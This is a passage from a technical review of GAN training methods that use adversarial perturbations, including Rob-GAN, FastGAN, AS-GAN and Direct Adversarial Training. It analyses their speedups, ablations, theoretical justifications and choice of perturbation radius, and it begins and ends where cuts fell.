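| ImageNet, 143 classes, 128 pixels | 26.12 | 33.81 | 30.83 | 33.98 |

Rob-GAN is clearly better only at 64 pixels. At 128 pixels it has a higher Inception Score but a worse FID, and on CIFAR-10 it is worse on both metrics. Two of the three researchers had designed Rob-GAN, though by then they used it as a baseline for its successor.

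### A more robust classifier

Rob-GAN was also meant to reduce robust overfitting. Liu and Hsieh tracked the average size of the input gradient as they trained a classifier against PGD on CIFAR-10. The average settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on the test images. They reasoned that a generator could supply unlimited new images on which to keep the gradient small.

After GAN training, Rob-GAN drops the real-or-fake task and fine-tunes the class output for a few more steps on attacked images, both real and generated. Liu and Hsieh compared the result with the same network trained by ordinary PGD training. They scaled pixel values to between $-1$ and 1, so a radius of 0.04 corresponds to about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

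| Radius | CIFAR-10, PGD training | CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN | Radius | ImageNet subset, PGD training | ImageNet subset, Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.02 | 69.15% | 70.41% | 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.04 | 53.74% | 57.43% | 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.08 | 23.58% | 30.25% | 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 3.7 points at a radius of 0.04 and by 6.7 points at 0.08, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The gains on the ImageNet subset are larger, but the baseline there is weak, classifying only 20% of clean images correctly. All the robust accuracies were measured under PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower them. Rob-GAN also has to train a whole GAN first, so it takes a lot of compute to produce a robust classifier.

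### Does the speed argument hold?

Liu and Hsieh explain the faster convergence with a bound. Suppose that the discriminator currently gives every generated image a probability near 0 of being real, and that the generator wants to raise it to 1 with its next update. Let $L_D$ be the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, and $L_G$ the fastest rate at which the generator's images change with its weights $w$. Then

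$$1\approx D(G(z;w_{t+1}))-D(G(z;w_t))\le L_D L_G\,\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|$$

so the weights must move by at least $1/(L_DL_G)$. If the discriminator is fragile, $L_D$ is large and a tiny movement may be enough. Liu and Hsieh conclude that the generator then takes small steps and converges slowly.

The inequality supports only part of this argument. It gives the minimum distance the generator's weights must move to fool the discriminator completely. That distance is longer with a robust discriminator, so a negligible change to the weights isn't enough. But the bound doesn't show that the generator covers the distance any faster, or that its images become more realistic along the way.

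With plain gradient descent, a smaller $L_D$ may even slow the generator down. If the generator simply maximises $D$, its gradient has norm at most $L_DL_G$, so with a learning rate $\eta$ each step raises $D$ by at most about $\eta(L_DL_G)^2$. Fooling the discriminator then takes at least $1/\big(\eta(L_DL_G)^2\big)$ steps, and halving $L_D$ quadruples this minimum. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, weaken this effect but don't reverse it.

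Robustness can help only if the discriminator still separates real images from generated ones, a condition the bound leaves out. A discriminator that gives every image the same score is perfectly robust, and the bound implies that the generator would have to move infinitely far to fool it. But the generator would get no gradient and learn nothing.

A robust discriminator can be hard to train. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports attempts to adversarially train detectors that distinguish real photographs from generated ones. With PGD and a radius of 8/255, the loss stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing, and training didn't converge at smaller radii either. The differences between real images and good fakes may be so faint that small perturbations erase them. A GAN's discriminator has an easier task early in training, when the fakes are crude,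 but it may face the same problem as the fakes improve.

The evidence for faster convergence therefore comes from the training curves rather than the bound. The curves support an effect of the attack on the ImageNet subset, because Liu and Hsieh tested the attack with the loss held fixed.

### Epochs are not hours

The three- to sevenfold speedup is measured in epochs, and each epoch takes longer with the attack. An ordinary discriminator update needs one pass on real images and one on generated images. PGD-K on the real images adds $K$ more, so the update takes $K+2$ passes instead of 2. If the attack cuts the number of epochs by a factor of $S$, the discriminator's share of the training time falls by a factor of only $2S/(K+2)$.

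| Attack steps | Passes per discriminator update | Speedup if epochs fall 3× | Speedup if epochs fall 7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

In the table, the number of epochs saved is the same for any number of attack steps, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The table also leaves out the generator's passes, which the attack doesn't affect, so the real slowdown is somewhat smaller. With seven steps, training would still be slower overall even if it needed only a third as many epochs.

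The attack slows training especially in GANs that update the discriminator several times for each generator update. Zhong and colleagues ran Rob-GAN on CIFAR-10 with three attack steps and five discriminator updates, which adds 15 passes before each generator update. Across their datasets, an iteration of Rob-GAN took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as one of SN-GAN. To reduce this time, they replaced PGD with free adversarial training.

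## FastGAN: free adversarial training inside a GAN

Zhong and colleagues built FastGAN in 2020 by replacing Rob-GAN's PGD attack with free adversarial training. In their experiments, it usually made better images than SN-GAN and Rob-GAN, and it needed much less time on larger images. But they also changed the loss, the number of discriminator updates and the learning-rate schedule, and these changes explain much of the improvement. Liu et al. later gave the same name to an unrelated model that can learn from fewer than 100 images (*Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-Fidelity Few-Shot Image Synthesis*).

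### One training iteration

Let $x_r$ be a minibatch of real images with labels $y_r$, and $x_f$ a minibatch of generated ones with labels $y_f$. Each iteration ends with one generator update:

```
1  generate a minibatch (x_f, y_f)
2  load a minibatch (x_r, y_r)
3  repeat twice:
4      run one pass on x_r + δ; keep the gradients for the weights and for δ
5      update the discriminator's weights
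6      δ ← δ − ε · sign(g_δ); clip every entry to [−ε, ε]
7      run one pass on x_f; update the discriminator's weights again
8  generate a new minibatch, run one pass on it, update the generator
```

Lines 4 to 6 are free adversarial training with a replay count of 2. The discriminator maximises its objective here, so an attack has to lower it by moving the perturbation against the gradient. The algorithm doesn't perturb the generated images in line 7, and both replays use the same ones, so the generator doesn't have to run again. The algorithm allows several discriminator steps (lines 1 to 7) before each generator update, but all the experiments used one.

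The attack is weak with only two replays. If the perturbation $\delta$ carries over from the previous minibatch, as in free adversarial training, it does not fully adapt to the new images before the next minibatch begins.

### The loss function

As in Rob-GAN, the discriminator has two outputs: a raw real-or-fake score $D(x)$ and, from an auxiliary classifier, a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for each class. The discriminator maximises $\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_f$, and the generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_G$:

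$$\mathcal{L}_r=\mathbb{E}\big[-\max(0,\,1-D(x_r))+\log p(y_r\mid x_r)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\mathbb{E}\big[-\max(0,\,1+D(x_f))-\alpha_f\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_f)\,\|\,u\big)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathbb{E}\big[-D(x_f)-\alpha_g\log p(y_f\mid x_f)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution over the classes. The published formula for $\mathcal{L}_r$ uses the class probability instead of its logarithm, which is probably a misprint.

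The terms with $\max$ form the hinge loss. A real image adds to the discriminator's loss only if it scores below 1, and a generated image only if it scores above $-1$. Pushing scores past these margins doesn't reduce the loss further. The generator's loss uses the raw score, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the discriminator gives a generated image a very low score. Rob-GAN used log-probabilities, and Zhong and colleagues switched to the hinge loss to reduce vanishing gradients and instability.

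The hinge loss also changes what the attack does. When a real image scores well above 1, the hinge term has no gradient, so only the class term $\log p(y_r\mid x_r)$ affects the perturbation. The attack then targets the discriminator's class prediction rather than its real-or-fake score. FastGAN may therefore do little to make the real-or-fake score robust around the real images that score highest.

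The KL term is meant to stop the generator from settling on one typical image per class, which the reward for easily recognised images encourages. With $C$ classes, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,u\big)=\log C-H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the class prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. For ten classes, the KL term is 2.30 if the classifier puts everything on one class, 1.61 if it splits evenly between two, and zero if it spreads its prediction evenly over all ten. The discriminator thus learns to be unsure about the class of generated images, while the generator still tries to make the class recognisable. If the generator keeps making the same typical dog, the discriminator can learn to withhold the label from it.

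The weight $\alpha_g$ sets how strongly the generator is trained to make its images recognisable. On CIFAR-100, roses generated with $\alpha_g$ between 0.8 and 1 all had the same colour, while values between 0.2 and 0.4 gave several colours. At 0.1 the images were no longer recognisable. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.2 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 1 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, the subset of 143 ImageNet classes that Liu and Hsieh used.

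### Counting passes

The next table counts discriminator passes for the CIFAR-10 experiments, including one for the generator update because its gradient comes through the discriminator. The count for SN-GAN assumes its usual five discriminator updates. Rob-GAN also used five, each with three attack steps.

| Per generator update | FastGAN | SN-GAN | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack passes without a weight update | 0 | 0 | 15 |
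| Weight-update passes on real images | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Weight-update passes on generated images | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pass for the generator update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 26 |
| Measured seconds per 1,000 iterations | 95.5 | 245.1 | 385.1 |
| Milliseconds per pass | 19.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 |

The number of passes predicts the order of the three methods' running times but not the exact ratios. Rob-GAN needs 5.2 times as many passes as FastGAN but takes only 4.0 times as long. Rob-GAN's 15 attack passes add about 140 milliseconds to SN-GAN's time, or about 9 milliseconds each, which is less than half SN-GAN's average time per pass. An attack pass takes less time because it needs no weight gradients, no weight update and no new generated images.

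SN-GAN takes 2.6 times as long as FastGAN, more than the 2.2 times expected from the count. Part of the difference probably comes from spectral normalisation, which SN-GAN uses to rescale the discriminator's weights and FastGAN does not use. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that this took 10–20% longer than weight normalisation, a simpler method, on CIFAR-10, but that the extra time was negligible on larger images. FastGAN also generates two minibatches per iteration, compared with six for SN-GAN.

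The timings on ImageNet-143 fit this explanation. SN-GAN took 2.5 times as long per iteration as FastGAN at 64 pixels and 2.2 times as long at 128 pixels. The number of passes alone is enough to explain the difference at 128 pixels. On the full ImageNet, SN-GAN took 3.1 times as long, which neither the number of passes nor spectral normalisation would explain.

### Where the time saving comes from

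SN-GAN runs no attack but makes as many discriminator updates as Rob-GAN, so its training time is a rough estimate of how long Rob-GAN would take to train if its attack took no time. With this estimate, we can divide FastGAN's fourfold speedup over Rob-GAN on CIFAR-10 into three parts.

| Change | Passes | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Free replay instead of PGD | 26 → 11 | 1.57 |
| Two discriminator updates instead of five | 11 → 5 | 2.20 |
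| No spectral normalisation, fewer generated images | No change | 1.17 |

If Zhong and colleagues ran Rob-GAN without spectral normalisation, an attack-free version would be faster than SN-GAN, and free replay could account for a speedup by a factor of up to 1.8. Either way, reducing the number of discriminator updates saves more time than free replay. Free replay contributes nothing to the speedup over SN-GAN, because SN-GAN has no attack to speed up.

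The table counts each replay as a full discriminator update, although the second replay uses the same images as the first. If both replays counted as one update and FastGAN made five such updates per generator update, as Rob-GAN does, 1,000 iterations would take roughly 350 to 400 seconds, about as long as Rob-GAN's 385. Free replay therefore saves time only if a second update on the same images is nearly as useful as an update on new ones.

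A GAN can also train with fewer discriminator updates without any attack. *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) applied spectral normalisation to both networks of SAGAN, an ImageNet model, and gave the discriminator four times the generator's learning rate. This kept training stable with one discriminator update per generator update, which takes three passes instead of FastGAN's five. With spectral normalisation in the discriminator alone and equal numbers of updates, the images collapsed early in training.

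### Image quality and training time

Zhong and colleagues compared FastGAN with SN-GAN and Rob-GAN on the smaller datasets. On the full ImageNet, with images 128 pixels wide, they compared it with published results for SN-GAN and SAGAN. SAGAN adds attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. All the runs used one to four Nvidia 1080 Ti GPUs, and models being compared used the same number.

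| Dataset | Model | IS | FID | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SN-GAN | 7.47 | 14.59 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rob-GAN | 6.95 | 20.75 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastGAN | 7.76 | 12.97 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SN-GAN | 7.86 | 18.29 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rob-GAN | 7.24 | 28.27 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastGAN | 8.87 | 17.27 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-143, 64 pixels | SN-GAN | 10.70 | 29.70 | 62 |
| ImageNet-143, 64 pixels | Rob-GAN | 24.62 | 14.64 | 50 |
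| ImageNet-143, 64 pixels | FastGAN | 22.23 | 12.04 | 10 |
| ImageNet-143, 128 pixels | SN-GAN | 26.12 | 30.83 | 164 |
| ImageNet-143, 128 pixels | Rob-GAN | 33.81 | 33.98 | 50 |
| ImageNet-143, 128 pixels | FastGAN | 40.41 | 14.48 | 20 |
| ImageNet, batch size 64 | SN-GAN | 36.8 | 27.62 | 828 |
| ImageNet, batch size 64 | FastGAN | 51.43 | 22.60 | 371 |
| ImageNet, batch size 256 | SAGAN | 52.52 | 18.65 | 498 |
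| ImageNet, batch size 256 | FastGAN | 65.57 | 19.41 | 307 |

FastGAN has the best score in all but two comparisons. Its Inception Score is lower than Rob-GAN's on ImageNet-143 at 64 pixels, and its FID on ImageNet is slightly worse than SAGAN's.

FastGAN's lower Inception Score comes from its loss. When Zhong and colleagues trained it with Rob-GAN's loss, its score at 64 pixels rose to 25.49, above Rob-GAN's 24.62, but its FID worsened from 12.04 to 14.03. The KL term makes images more varied but harder to assign to a class. The Inception Score isn't designed to measure variety within a class, as the SAGAN paper points out, so FID is the better guide here.

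SAGAN's small lead in FID seems to come from its attention layers. Without them, SAGAN had an FID of 22.96 and an Inception Score of 42.87 after a million iterations. FastGAN, which has no attention layers either, beat both scores in 650,000 iterations.

The total training times are harder to interpret because they depend on when each run stopped. On CIFAR-10, all three models trained for nearly seven hours, during which FastGAN's generator received 240,000 updates, SN-GAN's 100,000 and Rob-GAN's 65,000. FastGAN's faster iterations therefore allowed more generator updates but didn't shorten the run.

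On ImageNet-143 at 128 pixels, FastGAN trained in an eighth of the time SN-GAN took, because each iteration was 2.2 times as fast and it ran for 120,000 iterations instead of 450,000. Zhong and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing how long the models took to reach the same score, and FastGAN was often two to three times as fast as the other two.

FastGAN finished its ImageNet run in 62% of SAGAN's time. Its iterations were only about 5% faster, so nearly all of the saving came from stopping after 650,000 iterations instead of a million.

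FastGAN was still improving when its ImageNet-143 runs stopped. Training for twice as long lowered the FID from 12.04 to 10.54 at 64 pixels and from 14.48 to 11.98 at 128 pixels. The longer runs took 20 and 40 hours, still less time than either rival took. The Inception Score at 64 pixels rose to 23.93 but stayed below Rob-GAN's.

### How much adversarial training contributes

In an ablation on the CIFAR datasets, Zhong and colleagues changed one part of FastGAN at a time.

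| Version | CIFAR-10, IS | CIFAR-10, FID | CIFAR-100, IS | CIFAR-100, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastGAN | 7.76 | 12.97 | 8.87 | 17.27 |
| No adversarial training | 7.79 | 13.93 | 8.38 | 19.43 |
| Constant learning rate | 8.09 | 14.67 | 8.95 | 19.53 |
| No KL term | 7.37 | 16.26 | 7.42 | 24.02 |
| Rob-GAN's loss | 7.14 | 20.90 | 6.26 | 43.69 |

On CIFAR-10, switching off adversarial training worsens the FID by about one point and hardly changes the Inception Score, while reverting to Rob-GAN's loss worsens the FID by 7.9 points. The learning-rate schedule, which halves the rate every 80,000 iterations, also matters more than adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training improves the FID by 2.2 points, about as much as the schedule does, while the new loss prevents the generator from collapsing.

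With Rob-GAN's loss, FastGAN scores 20.90 on CIFAR-10, practically the same as Rob-GAN's 20.75, so almost all of FastGAN's improvement over Rob-GAN comes from using a different loss.

Adversarial training looks more important when FastGAN is compared with SN-GAN, because the gaps between their scores are small. On CIFAR-10, FastGAN's FID is 1.6 points better than SN-GAN's, and adversarial training accounts for about 60% of that difference. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training moves FastGAN's FID from 1.1 points worse than SN-GAN's to 1.0 points better.

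Differences this small could be noise. Zhong and colleagues calculated the CIFAR FIDs from only 5,000 generated images and did not report how much the scores varied between training runs. In their setup, real CIFAR-10 images scored 5.30 instead of zero.

The ablation also doesn't compare adversarial training with the best alternative use of the same passes. The run without adversarial training took just as long, so it probably still replayed each minibatch without a perturbation. There is little reason to use the same images twice without an attack. A GAN that made its two discriminator updates on different images would take about the same number of passes and might do better.

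On ImageNet-143, Zhong and colleagues changed only the loss. The FIDs were:

| Version | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| FastGAN | 12.04 | 14.48 |
| No KL term | 13.94 | 17.51 |
| Rob-GAN's loss | 14.03 | 25.38 |
| Rob-GAN | 14.64 | 33.98 |

The last two rows give the best evidence that FastGAN's training procedure is faster than Rob-GAN's, because both use the same loss. At 64 pixels, both models trained for 120,000 iterations and reached almost the same FID, but FastGAN took a fifth of the time. Liu and Hsieh's settings for Rob-GAN at this size are five discriminator updates with five attack steps each. If Zhong and colleagues used these settings, Rob-GAN needed 36 passes per iteration and FastGAN needed five. The result suggests that most of Rob-GAN's passes were unnecessary. It doesn't show whether the attack that FastGAN keeps is useful, because there was no run without it.

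No experiment on the full ImageNet isolates adversarial training either, but there is some indirect evidence that it helps. In the experiments that introduced spectral normalisation, GANs without any normalisation collapsed at the start of training on ImageNet, even with the hinge loss. FastGAN trained successfully without spectral normalisation in its discriminator. Adversarial training is a plausible reason, but FastGAN also differs in its auxiliary classifier, KL term and learning rates. Only running FastGAN on ImageNet without the attack would show whether adversarial training stabilised it.

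Liu and Hsieh did make such a comparison for Rob-GAN on ImageNet-143, and the attack helped considerably. Their attack was much stronger than FastGAN's two replays, so the result may not apply to FastGAN.

### The follow-the-ridge explanation

Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for making the discriminator robust. It builds on a method called follow-the-ridge, from Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*. Let $g$ be the generator's weights, $d$ the discriminator's, and $f(g,d)$ the objective that the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. The ridge is the set of points where the discriminator is at its best against the current generator. If training is on the ridge, an ordinary generator update moves it off, because the best discriminator for the new generator is slightly different. Follow-the-ridge adds a correction to the discriminator's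 update:

$$d\leftarrow d+\eta\nabla_d f+\eta H_{dd}^{-1}H_{dg}\nabla_g f$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H_{dd}$ contains the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the discriminator's weights, and $H_{dg}$ contains the mixed second derivatives. The correction moves the discriminator by roughly as much as its best response changes. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate, the method's stable points are local minimax points. At such a point, the discriminator is a local best response, and no small change helps the generator once the discriminator has adjusted to that change.

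Inverting $H_{dd}$ would take far too much computation for a large network, so Zhong and colleagues replace it with $-I$, the negative identity matrix. The update becomes

$$d\leftarrow d+\eta\nabla_d f-\eta H_{dg}\nabla_g f$$

The link to robustness takes three more steps:

1. The vector $H_{dg}\nabla_g f$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\nabla_g f\|^2$ with respect to $d$. The discriminator is therefore maximising $f$ minus a penalty on the size of the generator's gradient.
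2. The generator's gradient reaches it through the images. If those images change at a rate of at most $L_G$ as the weights change, the gradient is at most about $L_G$ times the discriminator's gradient with respect to the images.
3. Making the discriminator's input gradient small therefore keeps the penalty small, and adversarial training is one way to do that.

Replacing $H_{dd}$ with $-I$ removes the guarantee. One of Wang and colleagues' test problems is $f(g,d)=3g^2+d^2+4gd$. The point $(0,0)$ is a bad outcome because $f(0,d)=d^2$, which makes $d=0$ the worst choice for the discriminator. The original method moves away from this point. The simplified update, with equal and small learning rates, changes $(g,d)$ by $-\eta A(g,d)^\top$, where

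$$A=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\20&14\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are about 19.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the simplified update converges to the bad point. It can also move away from a good point, as it does from $(0,0)$ when $f(g,d)=-3g^2+2gd-\tfrac14d^2$. Here the best response is $d=4g$, which leaves the generator with $g^2$ to minimise, so $(0,0)$ is the correct solution.

Zhong and colleagues offer a stability proof for their version, but it also sets $H_{dd}=-I$, so it covers only problems where the simplified update is identical to the original. The proof also assumes that training ends at a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by slightly changing its own weights while the other stays fixed. Wang and colleagues doubt that GAN training ends this way, citing evidence that good generators often end at saddle points of their own loss instead of minima.

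Bounding the generator's gradient by the discriminator's requires a limit $L_G$ on how fast the images can change with the generator's weights. FastGAN's training doesn't enforce this limit. If the images become more sensitive to those weights, the generator's gradient can grow even as the discriminator becomes more robust.

FastGAN also departs from the theory by perturbing only real images, as Rob-GAN does. The theory's penalty applies to the discriminator's gradient at generated images, because the generator's weights affect $f$ only through those images.

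There is little evidence that even the original follow-the-ridge method improves image generation. Wang and colleagues tested it on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, using an iterative approximation to the inverse. The gradients of both networks shrank much faster than in ordinary training, but the images were not clearly better. Later work on follow-the-ridge has not always adopted the shortcut; *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025), for example, keeps the inverse matrix. The theory may have suggested a useful method, but the justification for using it has to come from FastGAN's results.

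### Replications and related methods

No one seems to have independently replicated FastGAN's results. A thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, *Towards Fast and Stable GAN via Free Adversarial Training*, describes the same approach and reports gains in speed and quality on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-143. It appears to come from the same project, so it adds little independent support.

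*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies free adversarial training to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, and to consistency models, which need only one or a few. With the same number of weight updates, training was 2.6 times as fast as with PGD, and the results were comparable or better. FastGAN's comparison doesn't hold the number of updates fixed, so this is a cleaner measure of the speedup.

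Other researchers have reduced GAN computation without using an attack. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks in One Stage* trains the generator and discriminator together instead of alternating between them, and reports a 1.5× speedup over ordinary GAN training on several datasets and network designs.

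## Setting the perturbation in a GAN and testing whether it helps

Adding an attack to a GAN means choosing how far it may move each pixel, which images it perturbs and how many steps it takes. Most published settings are much weaker than those for robust classifiers. Few of the papers include controls to show whether the attack itself improved the images, so anyone who adopts their settings should run those controls.

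### Converting published radii

GAN code usually scales pixel values from −1 to 1, while work on classifiers usually gives the perturbation radius in levels out of 255. One level is 2/255 on the GAN scale, so multiplying a radius by 127.5 converts it to levels. The table converts the radii that Zhong and colleagues used. It also includes AS-GAN, a similar method from *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

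| Method | Data | Published radius | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastGAN | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| FastGAN | ImageNet | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| FastGAN | ImageNet-143 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| Rob-GAN, as run by Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| AS-GAN | All datasets | 1/255 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Robust classifiers | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 |

The perturbation radius in AS-GAN has two possible values because Liu and colleagues scale their images to between −1 and 1 but don't say whether the radius refers to the original or the scaled images. If the code adds 1/255 to the scaled images, the change is only half of one pixel intensity level.

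On CIFAR-10, FastGAN's radius is about a tenth of the usual one for classifiers. The difference is smaller on the larger photographs in ImageNet, where classifiers often train at a radius of 2 or 4. Zhong and colleagues found their settings by hand and don't explain why a subset of ImageNet needs three times the radius of the full dataset.

### How image quality depends on the radius

Zhong and colleagues tried several radii on the CIFAR datasets and got the best results on both at 0.006. They describe the quality curve as V-shaped and attribute its unevenness to randomness in training. They chose the radius using the same scores they used to compare FastGAN with other methods, which slightly favours FastGAN.

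AS-GAN offers better evidence, and its training procedure is nearly the same as FastGAN's. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Update the discriminator on a minibatch of clean real images and one of generated images, and keep the gradient with respect to the real images.
2. Move every pixel of the real images by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the discriminator's objective.
3. Update the discriminator again, on the perturbed real images and the same generated ones.
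4. Update the generator.

This is free adversarial training with a replay count of 2, except that the perturbation starts from zero for every minibatch. AS-GAN's controls are therefore also relevant to FastGAN.

Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional GAN (DCGAN) on CIFAR-10 three times at each of several perturbation radii from 0 to 4/255. FID was better than the baseline at radii between 0.5/255 and 3/255, and best at 1/255. At 0.2/255 the attack made little difference, and the strongest attacks made the images worse than no attack.

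With a radius of zero, AS-GAN updates the discriminator twice on the same images. This gave about the same FID as the ordinary GAN, so the extra update doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing the gradient with Gaussian noise gave a slightly worse FID than the baseline, so the direction of the perturbation also matters.

These controls cover only CIFAR-10, where the attack gave a small improvement in DCGAN's FID, from 28.05 to 25.50. On CelebA, the attack improved FID from 20.45 to 10.90. Zhou and Krähenbühl also got most of their improvement on CelebA from random noise alone, so a noise control would have been most useful on that dataset.

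A large radius harms training because the perturbed image keeps its label. The discriminator is trained to give $x+\delta$ a high score because $x$ is a real photograph. If the perturbation is invisible, this training only discourages the discriminator from relying on invisible details. If the perturbation visibly degrades the image, the discriminator learns that images with this kind of damage are real. The generator then gets little or no signal to remove similar damage from its own images.

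Above a certain perturbation radius $\epsilon$, no discriminator can succeed. If a generated image differs from a real one by at most $2\epsilon$ in every pixel, an attack can move both to their midpoint, and the discriminator then receives the same image with both labels. Generated images rarely match a particular photograph this closely, but the textures and other faint details that distinguish them from real ones may be just as small. Images of a cat and a dog differ by much more, which is one reason a classifier can tolerate a larger radius.

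Sensible perturbation sizes to try on a new dataset are 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 levels. Liu and colleagues also recommend keeping the perturbation at zero early in training, when the discriminator may be too weak to withstand an attack.

### Direct Adversarial Training

Direct Adversarial Training (DAT) sets the size of the perturbation separately for each image. Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Direct Adversarial Training for GANs*, the first version of *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*. They started from the observation that a discriminator has no fixed target. A classifier should always label a dog as a dog, but an ideal discriminator ends up giving every image a probability of one half. DAT therefore pushes each real image towards the discriminator's current average output for generated images, and each generated image towards the average for real ones:

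$$\delta_r=-\epsilon\,\nabla_{x_r}\big|g_1(D(x_r))-\bar g_1(D(x_f))\big| \qquad \delta_f=-\epsilon\,\nabla_{x_f}\big|g_2(D(x_f))-\bar g_2(D(x_r))\big|$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the parts of the discriminator's objective for real and generated images, and the bar means an average over the minibatch. The discriminator then trains on $x_r+\delta_r$ and $x_f+\delta_f$. The generator's update uses no perturbation.

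DAT multiplies $\epsilon$ by the gradient itself, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. With $\epsilon=0.6$, DAT moves an image by 0.06 if its gradient has length 0.1, and by 1.2 if its gradient has length 2. FGSM would change every pixel of both images by the same amount. DAT's $\epsilon$ is therefore not a radius and can't be compared directly with the values in the table. Spectral normalisation aims to keep the length of the discriminator's gradient to at most 1, and a rough conversion is possible when this holds. A 32×32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so with $\epsilon=0.6$ the root-mean-square change is at most $0.6/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.011$. On a scale from −1 to 1 that is about 1.4 levels, similar to the other methods.

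The gradient-scaled step also changes what the attack penalises. An attack with a fixed radius adds a penalty proportional to the size of the gradient, as the first-order derivation showed. Suppose instead that a real image has a higher $g_1$ than the average generated image, as it usually does. DAT's perturbation is then $-\epsilon\nabla_x g_1$, and

$$g_1(D(x_r+\delta_r))\approx g_1(D(x_r))-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x g_1(D(x_r))\|_2^2$$

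The penalty is now on the squared gradient, so it weighs much more heavily on images where the discriminator is steep. If the code holds the perturbation fixed during the weight update, as is usual, the penalty's effective coefficient is $\epsilon/2$ instead of $\epsilon$.

The sign reverses when the discriminator gives a real image a lower score than the average generated one. Moving towards that average raises the image's score, so the perturbation makes the image easier to classify. Training then favours a steep gradient there, which Li and colleagues argue helps the discriminator correct its mistake. They call DAT adaptive because it limits the gradient only where the discriminator is doing well.

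Anyone implementing DAT should check where $g_1$ and $g_2$ appear, because the 2020 pseudocode swaps them in the two formulas. With the hinge loss, a real image that scores above 1 has no gradient under the formulas as written above, so it gets no perturbation, but it does get one under the swapped version.

### What DAT gains and what it costs

Li and colleagues added DAT to SN-GAN and to two GANs that give the discriminator an extra training task, SSGAN and InfoMaxGAN. STL-10 and LSUN-Bedroom are collections of photographs. Each cell gives the FID against training images, first without DAT and then with it.

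| Dataset | SN-GAN | SSGAN | InfoMaxGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.75 → 17.93 | 16.75 → 15.34 | 17.71 → 17.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.70 → 21.09 | 22.43 → 19.86 | 21.36 → 20.46 |
| STL-10 | 42.62 → 41.05 | 39.84 → 35.64 | 42.39 → 40.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.14 → 43.40 | 40.83 → 38.98 | 41.81 → 38.83 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 27.26 → 24.10 | 23.54 → 20.43 | 35.69 → 34.21 |

The FID fell with DAT in all 15 cases, by up to 13%, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. Li and colleagues used training settings that suited the original GANs, so tuning did not favor DAT in these comparisons. DAT also allowed a DCGAN to train at learning rates of 0.001 and above, where ordinary training failed.

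However, the comparison gives every model 100,000 generator updates, even though DAT needs more computation for each one. Ordinary training needs two training passes for each discriminator update, and DAT adds two attack passes. With five discriminator updates per generator update, DAT needs 21 passes instead of 11. Attack passes take somewhat less computation than training passes, but DAT may still take well over one and a half times as long. Li and colleagues don't test whether the original GANs would have caught up given the same training time.

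A variant called DATT trains on clean and perturbed images together. With the original GAN loss on CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID only from 26.98 to 26.77, and Li and colleagues don't think this justifies the extra time. But most of that time may be avoidable, because the attack pass already runs the clean images through the discriminator and could also supply their weight gradients, as it does in AS-GAN.

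In the same experiments, Li and colleagues ran AS-GAN's fixed-size attack on real and generated images. DAT did better than this attack by 0.3 points with the original and Wasserstein losses and by 2.1 points with the least-squares loss. The moving target and gradient-scaled step therefore seem to help, but sometimes only slightly.

### Which images to perturb

DAT improved SN-GAN's FID on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points when it perturbed both real and generated images, but by less than 0.3 when it perturbed only one of the two. Rob-GAN, FastGAN and AS-GAN perturb only real images, yet AS-GAN improved the FID by about two points on CIFAR-100. Several differences between the experiments could explain why AS-GAN gained more than DAT did from perturbing only real images.

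Liu and colleagues argue that an ordinary GAN already does adversarial training on generated images. A generator update with learning rate $\eta$ changes an image by about

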